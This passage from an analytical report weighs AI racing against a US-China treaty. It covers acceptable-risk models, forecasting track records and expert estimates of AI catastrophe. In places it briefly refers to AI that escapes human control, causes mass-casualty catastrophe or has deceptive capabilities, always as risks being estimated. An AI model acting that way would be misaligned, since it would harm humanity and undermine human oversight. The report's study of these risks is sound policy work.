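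Lower death rates do not have this limit. Jones says they are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, since both concern whether people are alive. So when γ is 2, halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. The threshold can therefore depend more on whether AI will cure aging than on whether it will make people rich.

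Giving the future more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't affect death rates. If AI halves death rates, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because many later generations would also live longer.

In another version of the model, each year of AI use adds risk. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction each year, a society with γ at 1 should use it for 40 years, accepting a total risk of 33% to become 55 times as rich. With γ at 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the society should not start at all at either value of γ. Jones made up the yearly risks for illustration, so these results mainly show how much the answer changes with the inputs.

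Like Bostrom's simplest model, these calculations compare using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk can be lowered might be better. These calculations also treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree and want lower limits on the risk.

Safety still matters when only present people are counted. At American values of life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives no weight to future generations and finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI is justified in most of his scenarios.

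### If the rival wins

None of these models distinguishes between a launch by one's own country and one by its rival. Someone who counts only years of life should hardly care who is first, as long as the winner shares the medicine, but someone who expects permanent oppression if the rival wins will care a great deal.

Suppose a country can race, with a 60% chance of finishing first and a 20% risk of catastrophe, or slow down alone, with a 40% chance and a 10% risk. Let a safe future under its own leadership be worth 1, catastrophe 0, and a safe future led by the rival some amount v. Racing is worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4v) and slowing down is worth 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6v). The two are equal when v is about 0.55.

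The 2024 simulation's values for safe futures led by China and the United States imply a v of 0.84, and anyone who accepts them should slow down. In Katzke and Futerman's example, Chinese dominance is no better than losing control, so v is 0 and the United States should race. People who hold these different values can reach opposite conclusions even if they agree on every probability.

Someone who dreads a world led by the rival has more reason to race than to slow down alone, but also more reason to want a reliable treaty. When v falls from 0.84 to 0, the value of racing falls from 0.75 to 0.48, because the country still has a 40% chance of finishing second. This makes a treaty that both sides keep more attractive compared with racing.

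### Futures worse than extinction

Bostrom's life-year model has no outcome worse than death, but some people fear that AI could create suffering on an enormous scale, called an "s-risk". *Nick Bostrom: Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post about the paper, mentions a milder, easily imagined example, the permanent and total victory of one's ideological enemies.

Even a small chance of a future worse than extinction can undo the case for building superintelligence. On the impersonal view, let a good future be worth 1, and let extinction and a future without superintelligence both be worth about 0. Launching then beats never launching at almost any probability of catastrophe, q. But if one catastrophe in ten leads to a future worth −10, launching is better only if q is below 50%. If that future is worth −100, q must be below about 9%.

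Whether this favors restraint depends on who would cause the suffering. If an uncontrolled AI would cause it, the danger is a reason to wait. If a cruel government with perfect control of its AI would cause it, v is negative, and the argument for racing rather than slowing down unilaterally becomes stronger. A treaty could reduce both dangers, unless enforcing it required the kind of global control that Bostrom warns might become totalitarian.

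### Thresholds by what is counted

The middle column of the table gives the highest catastrophe probability at which launching now is better than never launching. The last column gives how many percentage points a five-year delay must take off a 20% risk to be better than launching now. "None" means the delay is better even if the risk stays at 20%. The figures for a five-year delay follow from the models' formulas but do not appear in the original works.

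| What is counted | Launching now beats never if q is below | Reduction that justifies a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, who would live 1,400 years | 97% | 10.3 points |
| The same, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 7.7 points |
| People now alive, who would live 60 years | 33% | 1.8 points |
| Faster growth, γ close to 1 | 35% | 1.8 points |
| Faster growth, γ of 2 | 4.9% | none |
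| Faster growth, γ of 3 | 1.9% | none |
| Faster growth and half the death rate, γ of 2 | 29% | 1.3 points |
| Everyone who might ever live | almost 100% | under 0.1 points |
| The same, if one catastrophe in ten is 100 times as bad as a good future is good | 9% | none |

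## Forecasters' record on treaties and on AI progress

In the 2024 simulation of a race with China, a treaty attempt needed about a 12% chance of success, or less than 5% if the United States could resume racing with only a slightly smaller lead. These thresholds are useful only to someone who can tell a 2% chance from a 20% chance. Some people, and lately some AI systems, have forecast political questions well up to about a year ahead. Forecasters have done much worse on AI progress, and nobody has a record of forecasting whether countries would keep an AI treaty.

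### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives a treaty a 16% chance and no treaty follows, that outcome alone does not show whether 16% was a good estimate. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions with known answers. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events to which they give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score, a common overall measure, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

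Suppose ten pairs of countries are negotiating and one pair signs a treaty.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the pair that signs | Forecast for each other pair | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects no treaties | 0% | 0% | 0.100 |
| Treats all pairs alike | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Picks out the likely pair | 70% | 5% | 0.011 |

The forecaster who treats all pairs alike is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which pair will sign, and scores hardly better than someone who expects no treaties. When events are rare, forecasters can get scores that look good without any skill. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with one another and with simple rules, such as assuming that nothing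 will change or that the current trend will continue.

It also takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. If 20 separate treaties each had a 16% chance, the chance that none of them went ahead would be 3%. If each had a 2% chance, it would be 67%. Twenty failures in a row would be good evidence against the higher figure, but the United States and China will not negotiate 20 separate AI treaties. To judge how far to trust a forecast of one, readers have to look at how forecasters do on similar questions.

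### Politics up to a year ahead

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, whose Good Judgment Project collected forecasts of geopolitical events from thousands of volunteers in the early 2010s. They called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters. Mellers and colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to an Economist article in the Hindustan Times. Some people are clearly better at forecasting than others, but accuracy falls as the events get further away. Forecasting a treaty in 2030 or 2035 means predicting several times further ahead than 300 days.

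In 2026 AI systems roughly caught up with the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit with Mellers as a scientific adviser, compares the two groups on a question set called ForecastBench. In July the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. AI systems are also doing well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest on a forecasting website. Humans took the top two places in the spring, and an AI came third. In July the site's users gave an AI a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. An AI won it in September, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

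Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes that AI has caught up. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench uses human forecasts from 2024, which superforecasters made largely alone and seldom updated, although the original project found that teams consistently beat individuals. The company also suspects AI systems of copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on some questions, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, matched those prices almost exactly.

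Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, human or AI, reliably beat the market prices they saw, though the Cassi system and the median superforecaster both came close. This matters for treaties because few people bet on or forecast them, so there is no well-informed price to copy.

Humans did better in older comparisons. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's professional forecasters beat its bots in each of four quarters up to mid-2025, and in three of them the margin was larger than chance would easily explain. The contests of 2026 are better evidence about current systems, though the Metaculus Cup covers only about four months and its human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. AI and human forecasters seem roughly equal on questions that resolve within months, but nobody has rigorously tested AI forecasters over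 several years.

The lower price of AI forecasts may be the more practical change. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from an AI forecaster costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An official could therefore request forecasts for 20 versions of a treaty instead of one vague one.

### The chance that the United States and China sign something

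Signing a treaty, ratifying it and opening a dialogue are public events with dates, much like the events in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus has one question on whether the US and China will both have signed a treaty by a given year, and another, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024). Being party to a treaty is a stricter condition than having signed it, because a country normally becomes a party only once it has ratified the treaty and the treaty has taken effect.

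| Question | Date of forecast | For 2030 | For 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Signed | October 2025 | 26% | 40% |
| Party to | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Party to | October 2025 | 16% | 25% |

The October figures, from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, are the best guide to the effect of wording because they share a date. On the 2030 question, the forecast was 26% for a treaty being signed and 16% for one taking effect. Comparing January's 35% for signature with October's 16% would exaggerate the effect of wording, because the signature forecast fell nine points between those months. If the same people had answered both questions in October, their forecasts would imply that a signed treaty had roughly a 60% chance of taking effect in time.

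In October, however, only 26 forecasters had answered the signing question and 22 the other, compared with 627 for a question about when AI will be able to write programs that can themselves program AIs. With so few forecasters, a handful of new ones can shift the figure. The October forecasts also predate the dialogue that the two governments announced in September 2026.

Both questions cover any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". An agreement to exchange information about large training runs might qualify, although it would be nothing like the worldwide halt that Scher and colleagues propose. For his July post, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a stricter agreement, a US-China treaty to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic verification of data center activity. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen 2.2%. Alexander rejected these forecasts because he thought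 the question was too unlike the ones on which AI forecasters have proved themselves. His friends and allies have put much of their money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he admitted that it looked bad to reject the forecasters the first time they challenged his worldview.

He is partly right. Forecasters are familiar with negotiations between great powers, and the history of such talks would suggest a low probability. But they have little experience predicting how governments will react if AI becomes much more capable or frightening.

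Whether a treaty is worth seeking could depend on which of these forecasts is used. A 16% chance is above the simulation's 12% threshold, while 1% and 2.2% are below even the lower threshold for a government that can resume racing. But the thresholds apply to the chance that an attempt succeeds, and these forecasts also include the possibility that nobody makes a serious attempt. If there is a 40% chance of a serious attempt, and there can be no treaty without one, then a 16% chance of a treaty means that an attempt would succeed 40% of the time, and a 2% chance means that it would succeed 5% of the time.

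Only trivial parts of the forecasts have resolved so far. In Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, for example, 11 people gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale. The condition was met and no treaty followed. Their Brier score was 0.0001, but a forecast of 10% would have scored 0.01, which is also excellent.

### What negotiators expect

Late in 2026, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had interviewed leading arms-control negotiators, published an analysis headed "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". The brothers run Gladstone AI, a company that assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government. Jeremie Harris told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that a treaty was a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it, and that the United States does not yet have the technology to be confident that China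 has stopped.

The brothers do expect an attempt at a different kind of deal. They think an AI accident will eventually kill many people, perhaps by cutting off electricity to a large region for weeks, and that Trump will then negotiate directly with Xi. American presidents can make some international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires, so the negotiators' doubts about ratification do not rule out such a deal. Their doubts about verification apply to it as much as to a treaty. An expected-value comparison could count the deal as negotiated restraint even if Metaculus did not count it as a treaty.

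People who have dealt with China on AI are also cautious. Seth Center, who led the American delegation at talks in Geneva in 2024, recalled in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side had sought geopolitical advantage instead of taking the risks seriously. He said that more Chinese researchers had since become worried and that China's leaders were speaking a little more openly about safety. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September 2026 summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation*.

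Specialists know things that a Metaculus user may not, such as what the other side said in negotiations and how inspections work. But they rarely give probabilities, and their predictions can be too loosely worded to score. Shortly before the US-China summit, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, said he was not optimistic about anything beyond a statement of principles. He thought the two sides were unlikely to agree on concrete steps such as a joint working group, according to Hindustan Times' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The two governments then agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That is more than a statement of principles but less than a body with authority to negotiate, so one could reasonably judge Jiang's prediction either right or too pessimistic.

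### After the signature

Even a perfect forecast of whether a treaty will be signed would leave out much of what determines its value. The United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty to cut their nuclear arsenals, in 1993, but they never implemented it, and Russia withdrew in 2002, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026) recounts. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, and it took effect in February 2011 after what a Lawfare podcast describes as a lengthy ratification process in the Senate. But the pandemic stopped on-site inspections in 2020, the invasion of Ukraine disrupted them again in 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspectors therefore worked normally for only about nine of the treaty's 15 years.

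Forecasters could be tested on public events such as ratification, suspended inspections and withdrawal. They have no record on AI treaties because there hasn't been one yet. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose might also have to last decades, and no one has shown much ability to forecast anywhere near that far ahead.

Forecasts of secret cheating are harder to test, even in principle, because they are scored against what inspectors find. Suppose ten countries sign a treaty, three cheat, and inspectors catch one of the three. If all the cheating came to light, a forecaster who gave each country a 30% chance of cheating, which is exactly the true rate, would get a Brier score of 0.21, and one who said 10% would get 0.25 (lower is better). But on the public record, which shows only one cheat, the 30% forecast scores 0.13 and the 10% forecast scores 0.09. The better countries hide their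 cheating, the more the scoring favors forecasters who gave it a low probability.

These gaps can matter as much as the forecast of signature. Suppose the chance of a treaty taking effect by 2030 is exactly 16%. If there is an 80% chance that both sides comply and a 70% chance that a treaty they comply with lasts long enough, the chance of lasting restraint is 9%. If those chances are 50% and 30%, it is 2.4%. Officials can't determine from any forecasting record which pair of figures to use.

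### Underestimating AI progress

Forecasters have more of a record on AI progress, which they have tended to underestimate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities on 172 questions about threats to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that participants had given to four AI outcomes that occurred.

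| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These were bad misses. A forecaster who gives 2.3% to something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.95 on that question, close to the worst possible. But rapid improvement in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

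Participants also don't seem to underestimate technology in general. They expected far more carbon capture and much cheaper green hydrogen than the world had by 2024. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than simple forecasts that assumed no change or a continuing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't beat trend extrapolation. Participants' accuracy on these questions had no clear connection with how likely they thought extinction was.

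The pattern continued after 2022. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Developments that company leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months. Todd also reports that his own forecasts were too low. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts, but it reached 94% by September.

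Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was around 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Earlier that summer, top human and AI forecasters still put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). AI forecasters evidently still underestimate AI progress, despite their skill on other subjects.

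The forecasts for 2025 that the research organization Epoch AI reviewed were closer to the outcomes. They covered the year ahead and came from 421 people, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and X.

| Measure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
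| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The group was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, but predicted only about half the actual revenue. The survey also asked whether the risk ratings that OpenAI used to give its models in several areas would rise. The median probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show that the group lacks skill, but the results suggest that success in forecasting benchmarks may not carry over to risks.

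These forecasters followed AI closely, and half of them expected machines that could outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But those who expected such machines early did about as well as those who expected them later. Todd's account suggests another reason for the better results. His early forecasts fell between an older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024. They improved once he accepted, by the end of 2025, that the faster trend was continuing. Part of the bias may therefore disappear as forecasters adjust, unless progress speeds up again.

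Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, conclude that too few forecasts of artificial general intelligence have resolved to check their calibration. They also report that expected dates have kept moving earlier. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so repeated moves in the same direction are a sign that people are adjusting too slowly.

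Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now, so the bias does not extend to every kind of forecast. People who correct for past errors should therefore expect more capable AI sooner, without assuming that its effects on the world will come equally early.

### If AI arrives sooner than expected

Faster progress makes racing look more dangerous if safety depends on having time for research. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% now and falls by a tenth each year. It would be 22% after eight years but 33% after four. The difference would be smaller if more capable AI also sped up safety research.

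A treaty also delays the benefits of superintelligence for longer if superintelligence would otherwise arrive sooner. A treaty that lasts until 2045 postpones them by five years if it would otherwise arrive in 2040, but by 15 years if it would arrive in 2030. The longer delay matters a great deal to someone who counts only people now alive.

A treaty would also have to come sooner. If the 16% chance of a treaty by 2030 is spread evenly over the years from October 2025, the chance of having one by the start of 2028 is about 9%. New START took another ten months to come into force after it was signed. Inspectors would have less time as well. In the earlier example based on Aarne and Petrie's model, each month of secret work added five percentage points to a cheater's chance of winning, and inspectors had 4.8 months to catch it. If each month added ten points, they would have 2.4 months.

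But rapid progress could bring forward the accident that the Harris brothers expect to push Trump and Xi into a deal. Jiang also thought an agreement might require an accident or crisis. People who underestimate AI progress may therefore also underestimate the chance of restraint, though a deal made in a crisis might come too late or be badly designed.

The net effect of faster progress depends on which risks it raises. In the 2024 simulation, a treaty attempt with a 9% chance of success would be well worth making if faster progress raised only the American risk in a race, from 10% to 15%, but slightly worse than racing if it doubled the odds of catastrophe under every option, including the treaty.

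## Estimates of catastrophe and of how far a treaty would reduce it

The 2024 simulation assumed that a multinational consortium would lower the risk of catastrophe from about 15% in a race to 2%. Both figures were its author's guesses. Many people have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, and their estimates range from almost zero to 100%. A comparison of racing with restraint depends mainly on how far a treaty would lower that probability, which hardly anyone has estimated.

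### What forecasters answered

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports median forecasts from 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%, while superforecasters put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI experts gave extinction from AI about a 3% chance, and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds during the five-month tournament, although they could earn money by persuading one another.

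Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The commentator Richard Hanania reproduces a later survey, from December 2024, in which the median was 10%, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more.

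Whether an official uses the mean or the median estimate can change the decision. An official who thinks each of the 1,321 researchers is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because the median gives too little weight to a few very high answers. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, breaking a pause that the rival is certain to keep is worthwhile only if q is below 10%. The median of 5% is below that threshold and the mean of 16.2% is above it.

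*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revised their answers. They considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, including 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. A million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The 24 figures can't be added up to get a total risk, because the categories overlap and the sum would be above 180%. For example, an AI that helps make a bioweapon could belong in two of the categories.

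In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts from AI systems as well as people. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research, and the forecasts change weekly. The largest disaster on the dashboard is one in which AI directly causes the death of at least a tenth of humanity. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it had asked its panel of human experts a similar question in May and June, and also how the answer would change if AI progress by 2030 were slow or rapid.

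| Chance that AI causes the death of a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO's four models, at launch | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Human experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Human experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Later in September, the economist Tim Harford gave the dashboard's figure for 2050 as less than 5%.

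Language models agree much more closely than the researchers do when asked the same survey question. Kauk asked 241 models and got a median estimate of 10%, with 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right. Kauk thinks the models are probably echoing what people have published, since 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The more expensive models gave higher estimates, around 13% compared with 7% for the cheapest, but it is unclear whether they understand the danger better.

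### Definitions and disagreements

Some of these estimates only appear to conflict, because they define catastrophe differently. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 800 times the Delphi study's threshold of about one million deaths. The Delphi panel's 21.5% and AIRO's 0.47% could both be right, even though both refer to roughly the next five years.

None of the figures is q, because an overall estimate also reflects the chance that nobody builds superintelligence. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 5% chance this century, and thinks it would end in catastrophe one time in five, will report a risk of 1%. In 2022 the median superforecaster gave only a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while the median expert gave 9%. Their disagreement about extinction may therefore have been partly about how soon AI would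 become powerful. The human experts' 2026 forecasts also depend on how fast AI advances, since rapid progress multiplies their estimate for 2100 by five. The rapid-progress figures are closer to q, but they leave out a permanent loss of control that kills few people and include disasters from which humanity would recover.

Other disagreements remain even when people use the same definition. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20%, while the skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If each group's figure were its q, the worried group should refuse to break a pause whenever catastrophe is more than four times as bad as winning is good, and the skeptics only when it is more than 832 times as bad.

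It is hard to know how much of this gap comes from evidence. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually willing to take strange-sounding risks seriously. Participants also tended to be worried or relaxed about risks in general, and those who gave high probabilities for AI catastrophe gave high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war too.

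Wording has an even larger effect, at least on the public. When the institute asked ordinary people for odds (one in so many) instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million, enough to turn 5% into one in 20 million. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, because most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a much weaker effect on these groups would change their estimates enormously.

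### Why nobody can score them

Harford summarizes Philip Tetlock's method of testing forecasters as tying the forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This method does not work for forecasts of human extinction, because no one would be left to score them if they came true. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and there are no good proxies for the long-run outcome.

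Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the skeptics were right. An observer who had thought the worried group's 20% and the skeptics' 0.12% equally likely to be the right probability should, by Bayes' rule, still give the worried group a 44% chance of having been right.

In the tournament, the participants who did best on short-run questions did not agree about long-run risks. Across the 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each long-run risk, and none was statistically significant. Participants' accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI to the AI experts' 3%, or the other way round.

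Some people may still be skilled at judging such risks. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow-moving trends, which are a weak test of skill. More questions will resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI. But the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators, and where the two groups expect the same outcome, that outcome will not help determine which group is right about extinction.

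To find better questions, the Forecasting Research Institute therefore interviewed experts about which developments by 2030 would change their minds, and turned their responses into forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of extinction from AI given each possible answer to these questions. Judged by these estimates, the new questions were on average nine times as informative as well-known AI questions on forecasting sites. This shows which events would move these eight people's estimates, but not whether the estimates would move in the right direction.

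### Should governments use the numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in October 2026, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a skeptic of a probability estimate, and that all three fail for extinction from AI.

Forecasters can base their estimates on past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their choice of who counts as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. To estimate whether Greece would leave the euro, political forecasters could use looser comparisons, such as failed negotiations or countries that had left other international agreements. For extinction from AI, people have compared it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass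 deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

Without past cases, a forecaster could still estimate risk using a reliable model. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they understand how asteroids move, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. People trying to build quantitative models of AI risk are still working out what would make one rigorous. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists open questions and priorities for the field.

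That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. Forecasters have had no opportunity to show the skill at this kind of question that would justify trusting it, and because the tournament found no correlation, their success on other questions doesn't justify that trust either.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that legitimacy requires a government to justify restrictions on people, such as a ban on the open release of AI models, and that it cannot justify a burdensome policy with a number nobody can explain. They do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the institute's panel of AI experts and thinks highly of it.

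Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against these probability estimates, but a government that declines to use one still assumes one implicitly when it acts. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a country that breaks a pause its rival is certain to keep is acting as if q were below 10%, even if no official has said so. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others. But racing to superintelligence also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so a government that says the risk is small enough has to explain that judgment too.

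The essay is more convincing as a warning against fine distinctions. A policy that is right at a q of 12% and wrong at 8% depends on a difference no one can justify. One of Hanania's readers commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to make the risk far smaller. Anyone who agrees has less need of a precise figure, but would still have to choose between 0.12% and 20%.

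### Smaller disasters

Forecasters can build a track record on disasters that leave people alive to check the forecasts. Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger losses from smaller ones, and the AIRO dashboard includes several smaller ones, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its human panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave it 70%. Both groups see a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, so it may be possible to test this forecast soon.

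Forecasts of more serious events take longer to test. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* summarizes a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, in which the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts at solving problems in virology. Ten years without such an epidemic would be weak evidence about which rate was correct, since the probability of that outcome is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one.

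Small disasters may also have different causes from large ones. The panel thought a small one would most likely come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, neither of which has to involve an AI that people cannot control. Some panelists expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before any disaster killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, smaller disasters could make a catastrophe that large less likely.

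### What an overall estimate leaves out

Suppose one forecaster thinks the risk of catastrophe is 20% in a race and 4% under a treaty, and that a treaty is 50% likely. Another thinks the risk is 12% whatever governments do. Both will answer 12% if a survey asks only for the overall risk, even though the first thinks a treaty would reduce the risk by 16 percentage points and the second thinks it would make no difference.

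Someone who thinks a treaty is essential can still give a low estimate of catastrophe. If they put the risk at 30% without restraint and 2% with it, and the chance of restraint at 90%, their overall estimate is just under 5%. Another of Hanania's readers argued that optimistic forecasters may be expecting governments to ban or curb the technology, so it would be a mistake to cite their optimism as a reason not to restrict it. The institute's panel does expect some intervention. Its median expert and median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

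The Delphi study is more useful here because Saeri and colleagues asked experts about two scenarios, so their answers can be used to estimate how much a policy would change the risk. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would adopt pragmatic safety measures, their estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and all stayed above 5%. But the measures were much milder than a halt, and the study counted much less severe outcomes as catastrophes.

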